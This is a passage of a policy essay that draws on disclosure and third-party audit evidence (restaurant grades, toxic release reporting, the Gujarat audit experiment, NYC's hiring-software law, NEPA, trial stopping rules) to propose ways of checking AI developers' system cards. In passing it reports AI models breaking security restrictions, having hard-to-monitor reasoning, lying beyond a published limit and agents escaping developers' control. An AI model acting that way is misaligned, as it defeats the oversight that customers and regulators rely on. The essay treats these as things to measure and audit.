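Jin and Leslie (2019) argued in a reply that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to northern and central California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the benefits of the grades might have spread there. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, disputed this, noting that San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared in Los Angeles first and in other counties later. Instead, admissions fell equally in all of them from the first quarter of 1998.

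The outbreak is the better explanation, but Ho and colleagues haven't shown that the grades had no effect on health. Their corrected estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error includes a reduction in admissions of up to about 18% from compulsory grades. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reported an earlier study's finding that salmonella infections in the city fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after grades were introduced. A local outbreak or a change in the food supply could also have produced that pattern.

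Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so the evidence still suggests that diners used the grades and restaurants responded to them. We don't know whether fewer people got ill. A disclosure can complete the whole action cycle and still suffer from means–ends decoupling if, for example, restaurants get better at passing inspections in ways that don't prevent disease.

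### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and one of the company's American plants had a serious leak soon afterwards. Congress responded in 1986 by requiring manufacturers to report every year how much of each listed chemical they released. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory.

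Reported toxic releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999 (Currie and Schmieder, 2008, *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*). The EPA (2025) says they fell by 54% over the last 25 years, while the American economy grew by 75%.

Companies report these figures themselves. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. When plants reported large drops, the measured concentrations did not always fall by a similar amount. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, so misreporting may not explain all of the mismatch.

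De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many sets of measurements that range widely, about 30% of the figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. People who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. Reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not follow Benford's law. They concluded that plants weren't reporting accurate estimates for these two chemicals, though the test can't distinguish lying from careless estimation.

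Other evidence suggests that much of the decline was real. Currie and Schmieder describe an audit of plants that had reported large changes in the early years. It attributed over 90% of the reductions to changes in production and plant operations. Their own study found that babies in a county tended to be healthier in years when reported releases there were lower. The link was much stronger for chemicals thought to harm development than for others. It's hard to see why the numbers would predict newborns' health if plants had invented most of them. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found that the lead figures later became more accurate.

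Disclosure may have caused little of even the real part of the decline. Pollution laws also grew stricter over the same period. Every plant covered by the rule began reporting at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of similar plants that didn't report. Companies may also have switched to chemicals that weren't on the list.

It is also unclear who would act on the figures. A family living near a plant has a lot at stake, but it can't easily move house, and the figures describe the previous year. Journalists at ProPublica found entries on the EPA's public website that seemed to show extremely dangerous emissions but had led to no public outcry or enforcement. They then discovered that the figures were wrong. If local residents or officials had been using the inventory to make decisions, somebody would probably have noticed the errors earlier.

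### Moving mine safety records into financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American financial reform law, provides a much cleaner test. One section required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the country's financial markets regulator, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so any effect had to come from putting them where investors would see them.

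*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners didn't. Safety citations and injuries both fell at the affected mines relative to the others. In the version that the University of Chicago released, which covered 151 owners, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*.

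Labor productivity at the affected mines also fell. This was a cost, but it makes the safety improvement more believable, because a company that had only become better at hiding injuries would have had no reason to produce less. Christensen and colleagues infer from share price reactions and mutual fund holdings that investors had become more aware of safety.

Public companies differ from private ones in many ways, so some other pressure might have affected them more in those years. The study also doesn't show whether investors made much use of the records or whether executives simply disliked signing a report that listed them. Still, its design comes closer than the other two to isolating the effect of disclosure, and the effect it found is moderate and plausible.

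### Comparable measures, timing and power

Diners in Los Angeles could use the hygiene grades without knowing about food safety, because every restaurant had the same kind of card and the best grade was an A. *Full Disclosure* likewise calls for information in a standardized, comparable format. But a simple grade also gives companies an obvious target. Restaurants didn't gain customers by improving from 90 to 95, because both scores earned an A, and inspectors knew which restaurants they could help to an A with a few extra points.

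People also saw the grades at the door, before they had chosen. Investors likewise get a company's financial report while they are deciding whether to hold its shares. The mine study is the best evidence that this matters, because only the placement of the facts changed.

Readers also need something at stake and the power to act on it. Diners had both, since the food could make them ill and they could eat elsewhere. People living near a chemical plant had a stake but little power. This may be one reason it is so hard to say what the inventory achieved, but three cases are too few to separate the effect of one feature from another. The cases also differ in who produced the facts, since government inspectors judged the restaurants and the mines, while the chemical plants measured their own releases.

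How readers respond also depends on whether they know to expect a report. During 1998, some cities in Los Angeles County let restaurants choose whether to display their grade cards. In those cities, revenue did not differ detectably between restaurants with an A and those with a B or a C. Jin and Leslie suspect that diners didn't know the cards were optional and assumed that a restaurant without one hadn't been inspected yet.

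### Who reads a system card

A system card has several kinds of reader, who face quite different choices.

| Reader | Choice | What they have at stake | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customer | Which model to buy, and what to let it do | Errors, leaks and damage to its own systems | Buy another model or restrict this one |
| Ordinary user | Which chatbot to use | Bad advice, loss of privacy | Switch, usually within minutes |
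| Investor | Whether to buy or sell shares | The value of the shares | Sell, or press managers to change |
| Insurer | Whether to cover an AI company or its customers, and at what price | The claims it would have to pay | Raise the price, exclude a risk or refuse |
| Official | Whether to investigate or sue | Public safety | Act after release, but not block it beforehand |
| Researcher, journalist or watchdog | What to examine and publicize | Mostly their reputation | Inform or alarm the other readers |

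A card published on release day comes too late for the public to use it to influence the release, but customers usually decide whether to buy the model after that, so they can still use it. Investors who already hold shares can only react to it.

The measures are hard to compare. Meta and OpenAI define "High" differently, and NVIDIA uses a scale from 1 to 5. Developers also choose many of their own tests and change them as models improve. A customer who wants the less dangerous of two models therefore has no equivalent of the hygiene grade in a restaurant window. By Weil and colleagues' criteria, this is a reason to doubt that disclosure alone is enough.

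The most serious obstacle to customers acting on a system card is that the severe risks it describes fall mainly on other people. A diner who ignores a restaurant's C hygiene grade may get food poisoning. A law firm that buys a model capable of helping someone make a pathogen gets a better research assistant and faces no more danger from the model than anyone else does. Its purchase also barely changes the overall risk. Customers therefore have little reason to act on the card's account of catastrophic risks, even if they read it carefully.

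Customers have a much stronger reason to act on findings about how a model behaves while doing tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor, but that its reasoning was harder to monitor. A bank could use both findings to decide whether to let the model operate its computer systems and how closely to watch it. This part of a system card comes closest to a restaurant hygiene grade, because the bank would itself suffer any damage the model caused and can decide how much access to give it.

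Investors and insurers fall somewhere in between. A lawsuit like California's against OpenAI could cost both money. But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, and an insurer usually pays only up to its policy limit, so neither would bear more than a small part of the cost of a catastrophe. The mine study suggests an inexpensive experiment in which publicly traded developers would have to include their main safety results in their financial reports. Investors could compare mining companies' records of citations and injuries, so AI developers would have to report something just as concrete, such as the number of times they lost control of an agent during testing.

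Watchdogs provide the clearest recent examples of people using system cards. The Midas Project relied on them in 2026 when it accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and the Future of Life Institute's experts consulted them when grading companies. This fits the role Weil and colleagues give third parties, which is to turn complicated information into something other people can use. The watchdogs' work completes the cycle only if a customer, an investor or an official then acts in a way the developer notices.

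The rest of this picture is inferred from each reader's position. Records of what buyers, insurers and investors did after an unusually worrying card would be better evidence, although sales figures alone could mislead. Unlike a restaurant's C grade, a finding that a model is dangerous can attract customers, because it is often also a finding that the model is good at something. A security company might have bought access to Astra because of its "Critical" rating. The company would then be acting on the disclosure, but its purchase would give the developer a reason to build more models like Astra.

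## Independent checks on whether reports are true

Customers, investors and neighbours often cannot tell whether a company's report is true. An auditor could check it for them, but the company normally chooses and pays the auditor. A field experiment in India tested the effect of having someone else choose and pay the auditor.

### Pollution audits that nobody believed

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered the more polluting factories to submit annual environmental audits. Each plant hired an audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

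The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike them off for inaccurate reports. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that third-party audits of polluting plants were close to worthless. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, so auditors must often have skipped the measurements and made up the numbers. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use, and its staff reviewed them mostly as a formality. Factory owners went to court to end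 the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow up on them.

This is an unusually clear case of ceremonial disclosure, because hardly anybody made a decision that depended on the reports.

### What the experiment changed

In two industrial regions, 473 plants had to submit these audits. With the regulator's cooperation, the economists randomly put about half the plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010.

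| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who rechecked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of them without warning, usually within a couple of weeks |
| What accuracy earned | Nothing extra | In the second year, auditors received between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the rechecks |

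The colleges weren't eligible to audit plants of this kind, so they had no need to please the plants as customers. Late in the second year, they also rechecked some plants that were audited under the usual system, without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys.

### Honest reports and cleaner plants

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and droplets in smoke), but the rechecks found that only 41% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. An auditor inventing a number might well choose one in that range, because it keeps the plant legal without looking too good. Inspectors in Los Angeles produced a similar pattern when they gave so many restaurants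 a score of exactly 90.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors still reported too many particulate readings just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come just from attracting better auditors.

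The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Nearly all the improvement was in waste water, and the effect on air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance. The overall figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

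The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this. It threatened plants with closure or cut off their power over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 50% above the limit. A moderately dirty plant was unlikely to be punished after an honest audit, so it had little reason to change.

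Because plants were assigned to the new rules at random, these results don't have the selection problem that critics found in Michael Power's examples. The experiment also measured pollution itself as well as the paperwork. The results show that incentives can determine whether an audit is an empty ritual or changes what factories do.

The experiment covered one state, mostly textile plants, and only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might start to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

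### Why nobody can say which part worked

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so we don't know how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, rechecks or pay for accuracy.

They did have reasons to think the parts depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no rechecks can pocket the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Rechecks do less good if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency will keep getting work. And if a regulator assigns auditors but lets the fee fall below the cost of taking samples, no auditor will take any.

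There is some further evidence that accuracy pay affects reporting. At plants under the new rules, the pollution auditors reported fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the bonuses began. However, all the auditors became eligible for bonuses at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have contributed to the jump.

The experiment is more informative about which safeguards are not enough. Gujarat already had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and a threat to decertify dishonest firms, and its auditors still misreported on a large scale. People often propose similar safeguards for auditors in other fields, but in Gujarat these did little good as long as the plant chose and paid its auditor.

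### When companies police themselves

Regulators can't recheck everything, so much depends on what companies do unsupervised. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked when facilities that had made a symbolic commitment to regulate themselves went on to improve their compliance practices and results. They studied a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

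Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, for example by inspecting them often. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. A company under threat has a reason to promise whatever will make the threat go away, but regular inspections continue after the promise and give the company a reason to keep it.

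The inspections were not assigned at random, so heavily inspected facilities may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding about competitors fits Anthropic's explanation that it dropped its promise to pause because of its rivals. A company may find restraint easier if it knows someone is monitoring its competitors.

Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement. If the same is true of AI, voluntary frameworks will work best at companies that already have good compliance records.

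### Clinical trials that never report

An assessor can't check a report that was never submitted. Even in the Gujarat experiment, roughly 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the new rules made no clear difference to this. A similar problem arises in medical research, where a company could publish only the trials in which its drug worked. To prevent this, American law has since 2007 required the people responsible for many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, generally within a year of completing the trial.

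*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The researchers described compliance as "poor, and not improving", and thought lack of enforcement was the likely reason.

The US Food and Drug Administration can fine clinical trial sponsors up to $10,000 a day for reporting results late, so a sponsor that reports a year late could owe $3.65 million. But the agency's website shows no fines for these violations in the last five years, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation.

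On 30 March 2026 the FDA (2026) messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results, and asked them to comply voluntarily. Citeline, which follows the drug industry, puts the share of trials without results at 29.6%. That is lower than the 36% in the 2020 study, but the figures aren't strictly comparable, because the agency seems to have counted as missing results some trials that had permission to report late or whose results were still in quality control. The 2020 study left out trials with such permission and counted results in quality control as reported.

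The agency had no trouble finding late trials. The register is public and the deadlines are known, so three academics could list them. But no one expected to pay a penalty. Until that changes, DeVito and colleagues suggest that publishing each sponsor's record may help.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is closer to AI safety because it requires audits of algorithms. Employers that rely heavily on software to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test the software every year for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

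The main measure is an "impact ratio", which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of the men who apply and 40% of the women, the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the software without breaking this law.

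For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a similar count, 19 published audits in the law's first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

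These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. The duty applies only if the software is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a human's judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether its use qualifies, and two companies could use identical software while only one needs an audit. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some employers stopped using such tools. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

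Nearly all of the audits that the students found had ratios above 0.8. The software may be that fair, but the published results are probably better than the unpublished ones, because an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to keep it private. The largest possible fine for withholding an audit is $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

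The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. The staff also found at least 17 potential problems in the published audits of 32 companies, where the department had found only one.

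The Comptroller repeated the department's reviews, much as the engineering colleges had rechecked the work of Gujarat's auditors. Without this outside check, no one would have known how little the department's reviews found. Some of the 17 may turn out not to be violations, but the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

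### Who should choose, pay and recheck an assessor

AI developers should not choose their own assessors or negotiate the fees. A regulator could keep a list of qualified assessors and assign them to developers. The developers would pay into a common fund, which would pay each assessor a fixed amount that covers the work and does not depend on the findings. At present, a developer normally decides which outsiders to let in and on what terms, as Anthropic did with METR.

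Someone else should then repeat a sample of the assessor's work without warning. These reviewers should not compete with the assessor for the same developers' business, and an assessor whose findings don't hold up should lose money or future assignments. New York's experience suggests that someone should occasionally recheck the regulator as well.

This goes beyond the evidence in one respect, because Gujarat tested a complete package in a different industry. A government that adopted only the cheapest part, such as a list of approved assessors, couldn't expect the same results. Even with the full package, it would need to act on the assessors' findings. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters, which the regulator punished severely.

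The law also has to say who must report and by when. If AI developers could decide for themselves whether a model was dangerous enough to need an assessment, outsiders who found no assessment would not know whether the developer had broken the law or wasn't required to do one, which was also the problem for the students in New York.

### Few assessors and no agreed measure

One might object that none of this would work for frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers could use. But few organizations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and some of their staff have friends or former colleagues at the companies they would be assessing. Choosing an auditor at random would be a weak safeguard if there were only three candidates and two had conflicts of interest.

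The shortage of assessors weakens the case for random assignment but has little effect on the case for the other measures. A regulator can pay an assessor from a central fund even if only one is available. It could also assign the assessor to a company for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex work in which learning about a client is expensive. More people might enter the field if the fee were guaranteed. Finding someone to do the rechecks is harder, because in a small field the assessor and the rechecker will probably know each other and may exchange roles the next year. A government testing institute with its own staff could do some of this work.

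The lack of an agreed measure is a more serious problem. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same equipment, but nobody can repeat a measurement of a model's chance of contributing to a catastrophe. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even in New York, which had a formula for its impact ratio, the rules left auditors to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

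A system card contains many factual claims that a second team can check. The team can rerun a test on the same version of the model and compare the scores. It can also find out whether the developer reported every test it had planned, whether the model was tested with the tools customers would get, and whether a monitoring system was on for all the runs it supposedly covered. California's complaint against OpenAI is largely about facts of this kind. Several of the disputes over OpenAI, xAI and Google, however, were about what a promise meant, which rechecking wouldn't settle.

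To check a judgment about risk, a regulator could give the same evidence to two teams that don't consult each other. If the teams reached very different conclusions, readers would know not to rely heavily on either. Agreement would be less informative, since both teams might share mistaken assumptions.

A regulator can also test an assessor by secretly planting something for it to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal like this, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They didn't need to do this in Gujarat because pollution there already varied enough. For AI, the regulator could have someone train a harmless hidden ability into a model and see whether the assessor finds it. If an assessor misses several of these, its report that a real model has no dangerous abilities deserves little confidence. Even an assessor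 that finds them all might miss an ability that arose naturally, which could be harder to detect.

Gujarat's auditors earned more when their readings matched the rechecks, and those readings measured pollution, which is itself harmful. If AI assessors earned more for reproducing the score on a weak biology exam, they would have less reason to mention that the exam was weak, which is the kind of distortion Power warned about. Until better tests exist, penalizing assessors for false statements and missed tests would be safer than paying them for matching a score.

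## Tying a report to a decision inside the organization

Managers can ignore a report even after an independent assessor has confirmed that it is accurate. Some laws and professional rules try to prevent this by making the document part of how an organization decides. American agencies must compare alternatives before they approve a large mine or railway, and factories in some states must plan how they could use fewer toxic chemicals. Medical researchers choose in advance which results would end a trial, and chief executives must sign their companies' accounts.

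### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they build, fund or approve anything likely to affect the environment significantly. An agency first publishes a draft that compares the proposal with alternatives, including carrying on as before. Once the public has commented, the agency publishes a final version and then announces its choice in a "record of decision".

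The agency doesn't have to choose the least harmful alternative. The Supreme Court has said that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, 2025). But opponents can sue, and a court can cancel the approval if the agency ignored an important effect or can't reasonably explain its decision. The agency's recorded reasons, which a judge may later read, tie the statement to the decision. Historically, opponents have sued over fewer than 1% of the actions NEPA covers, but only about 1% of those actions need a full statement, so the threat of a lawsuit may matter more than it first appears.

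There is some evidence that the process changes projects. Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, examined environmental impact statements for oil and gas projects in four western states. The final decisions did substantially less environmental damage than the original proposals would have. Most of the reduction came between the draft and the final statement, when the public comments, and it was larger where the agency had considered more alternatives. Other environmental laws may have caused part of the reduction. Developers who expect to bargain also have a reason to ask for too much at first, which would exaggerate the improvement.

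Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction*, avoided the problem of inflated proposals by comparing 16 new land-use plans with the arrangements they replaced. The new plans put significantly stricter conditions on land use, with no significant change in jobs or drilling. With only 16 plans, the study could have missed a moderate economic cost. An environmental group helped fund the research but had no part in its design or analysis.

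Congress made another comparison possible in 2005, when it let the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, approve some wells without the usual review. *NEPA and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Statutory Categorical Exclusions* (Capone and Ruple, 2017) compiles the decisions one Wyoming office made between 2011 and 2014.

| Type of review | Average wells per decision | Land disturbed per well |
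|---|---|---|
| Waived, under the most common exemption | 3.6 | 8.31 acres |
| Short environmental assessment | 11.7 | 4.45 acres |

The difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Capone and Ruple think that reviewing wells together leads companies to share roads and equipment. That is plausible, but bigger projects can share more roads even without a review. They also report 2.70 acres per well for projects with a full impact statement. That figure is less reliable, because those projects came from other places and years, and the paper's own totals for them come to about half an acre per well.

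None of these studies could randomly assign projects to different reviews, so they only moderately support the view that having to describe alternatives changes what agencies approve, even when the law lets them approve the original proposal.

### Long statements and the Seven County ruling

The threat of a lawsuit also gives agencies a reason to write too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, cites an official survey of 656 final environmental impact statements from 2013 to 2018, which averaged 661 pages. Only 7% stayed within the 150 pages described in the regulations. The foundation says agencies were trying to "litigation-proof" their work. Companies describing risks to investors face a similar incentive, since judges were less likely to fault longer warnings.

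The Supreme Court took up this complaint in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025. A federal agency had written more than 3,600 pages about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. An appeals court still cancelled the approval, partly because the agency hadn't sufficiently considered the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. It held that the agency had to consider only the railway itself, and that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what a statement covers. In the opinion, excerpted in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". According to SCOTUSblog, he also blamed earlier court rulings for making "litigation-averse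 agencies" write ever longer statements.

Agencies now win more often. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner calculate in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* that agencies won 92% of the appeals decided in the rest of that year. The full-year totals imply a rate of roughly 60% before the ruling. The comparison rests on about 30 cases. Environmentalists quoted in Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Reassess NEPA Strategy After String Of Court Losses* (2025) also say they have become more cautious about suing. If they have dropped their weaker cases, the agencies' win rate understates how much the law has moved against environmentalists.

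Even when an agency loses in court, judges increasingly leave the approval in place while the agency corrects its statement, according to *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a review by the law firm WilmerHale. This weakens the link between the statement and the project. But courts still reject some statements that couldn't have affected the decision. In Alaska, a judge ruled against the Forest Service because it had defined a project's purpose so narrowly that no alternative could qualify.

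*Seven County* might improve impact statements if agencies write shorter ones that officials read, but it could also remove the main reason for taking them seriously. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, an essay critical of the ruling, argues that officials regularly soften projects once they know about the harm, but might never look for it if the law didn't make them. The studies of oil and gas projects all predate the ruling, so they can't show whether officials will keep softening projects when courts review impact statements less strictly.

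An AI company could write a similar statement before each release. It would compare realistic options, such as releasing the model as planned, restricting its most dangerous abilities, or waiting three months for better safeguards. The person who decides would record the choice and the reasons, and a regulator or court could send back a statement that left out an obvious option. The comparison with NEPA is imperfect because an agency usually judges somebody else's project, while the company would be judging its own product. The effects are also harder to estimate. An agency can count the acres that each option would disturb, but nobody can say with much confidence how much a three-month wait would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. A court that deferred to any reasonable estimate would therefore have to accept almost any estimate the company gave. The record would be more useful for narrower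 questions, such as why the company had rejected an inexpensive precaution.

### Plans that companies have to write but not follow

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 applies to companies that use more than a set weight of a listed chemical. They must report how much they use, and every two years they must write or update a plan that examines ways to use less. A state-certified planner and a senior manager must both sign the plan, but the company can then decide not to carry it out.

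The law's supporters expected it to produce more than ceremony because managers often don't know what their chemicals cost them, and may want to change for their own reasons once they have done the calculation. *Chemical Reaction*, an article in CommonWealth Beacon, describes a manufacturer, Acushnet, that had spent $20,000 a year on a toxic solvent for cleaning metal rings. It switched to a water-based cleaner that was cheaper and worked just as well. Acushnet had committed to environmental planning before the law, but its director of environmental affairs said the law "took us to the next level".

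Better evidence comes from comparing states. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on about 31,000 plants, including some in the 14 states that required pollution planning. Toxic releases fell further at plants that had to plan. The difference was roughly 30%, and it seems to have faded after about six years, perhaps because plants made the easy reductions under their early plans and mostly repeated those plans later.

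States with planning laws may also have put other kinds of pressure on polluters. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* partly addresses this problem by using the different dates on which states adopted their programs. It also found strong evidence that such programs can affect releases. Both studies rely on figures the plants reported themselves, and a planning program could change how carefully a plant measures its pollution as well as how much it releases.

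A report can lead to action when a named person has to look for improvements and the company has its own interest in what that person finds. An AI company could require a qualified engineer to write a plan every six months for reducing something countable, such as the number of test runs its monitors don't cover. The plan would list the options and their costs, and a manager would sign it.

This might work well for problems that hurt the company, such as stolen model weights or agents that damage its own systems. It would probably do less about catastrophic misuse, because most of that harm would fall on other people and the company would find no savings by planning. Deciding who must plan is also harder. A factory can weigh its solvent to learn whether the law applies, but developers disagree about which test results show that a model has become dangerous. The fading effect in Bennear's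 study also suggests changing the subject of the plan every few years.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Researchers running a long medical trial look at the results several times before it ends. If a treatment does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of suggesting an effect. If the researchers test ten times as the data accumulate and stop at the first "significant" result, that chance rises to about 19%. They therefore set stricter thresholds, called boundaries, for the early looks and write them down before seeing any results.

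In many large trials, an independent monitoring committee applies these limits. Its members see the results for each group of patients, which the people running the trial do not see, and recommend whether to continue.

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research program, tested whether a combination of estrogen and progestin would prevent heart disease in women after menopause. The trial enrolled 16,608 women, who took either the hormones or a placebo, and was due to last about eight and a half years. Breast cancer was a known concern, so the plan included a separate boundary for it, as well as a combined index of major illnesses and deaths to show whether the hormones were doing more harm than good overall.

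By late 1999 the monitoring board had noticed slightly more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots among women taking the hormones. No single disease had crossed its boundary, so the trial continued, but the board had the investigators tell participants about the risks in 2000 and again in 2001. At its tenth analysis, on 31 May 2002, the statistic for breast cancer was 3.19, past the boundary of 2.32 for that date, and the combined index also pointed towards harm. The board recommended stopping. The National Institutes of Health, which was paying for the trial, agreed, and in July the women were told to stop taking the pills.

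*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002) reported the results that month. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were about 8 more cases of invasive breast cancer, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 7 more coronary events than with the placebo. There were also 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures.

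This is a very clear case of a coupled report, because the criteria for bad news were set in advance and people with no stake in the treatment read the results. The rule still left room for judgment. The board considered the combined index as well as the breast cancer figure, and in 2004 the National Institutes of Health ended a companion trial of estrogen alone even though the results had not crossed any boundary.

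Stopping rules can also lead trials to overstate a treatment's benefit. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) found that trials stopped early because a treatment seemed to work reported considerably larger benefits than similar trials that ran to the end. A trial is more likely to cross a stopping boundary when chance has made the treatment look better than it is.

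An AI company could adopt much of this. Before testing a model, its staff would write down which results would delay the release and how many times they could repeat each test. The limit on repeats matters because a dangerous model with a 20% chance of passing a test by luck has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). A committee whose members own no shares in the company would see the raw scores before the product managers did, and the company would have to record its reasons if it rejected the committee's advice. xAI had already published a numerical limit on lying when it released a model that exceeded that limit, but xAI itself decided whether the limit applied.

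The comparison is weakest on what is measured. The monitoring board counted cancers and strokes, the harms that mattered. A company's tests give a score whose relation to any real harm is uncertain, so the committee could perfectly enforce a boundary that was set in the wrong place. The hormone trial also had a government sponsor with nothing to sell. A company that stopped a release might lose customers to a competitor the same week, and would be much more tempted to argue with the committee.

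### Executives who sign the accounts

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, senior executives said they hadn't known what their staff were doing. Congress made that excuse harder to use with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report, stating that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's controls and any fraud by managers.

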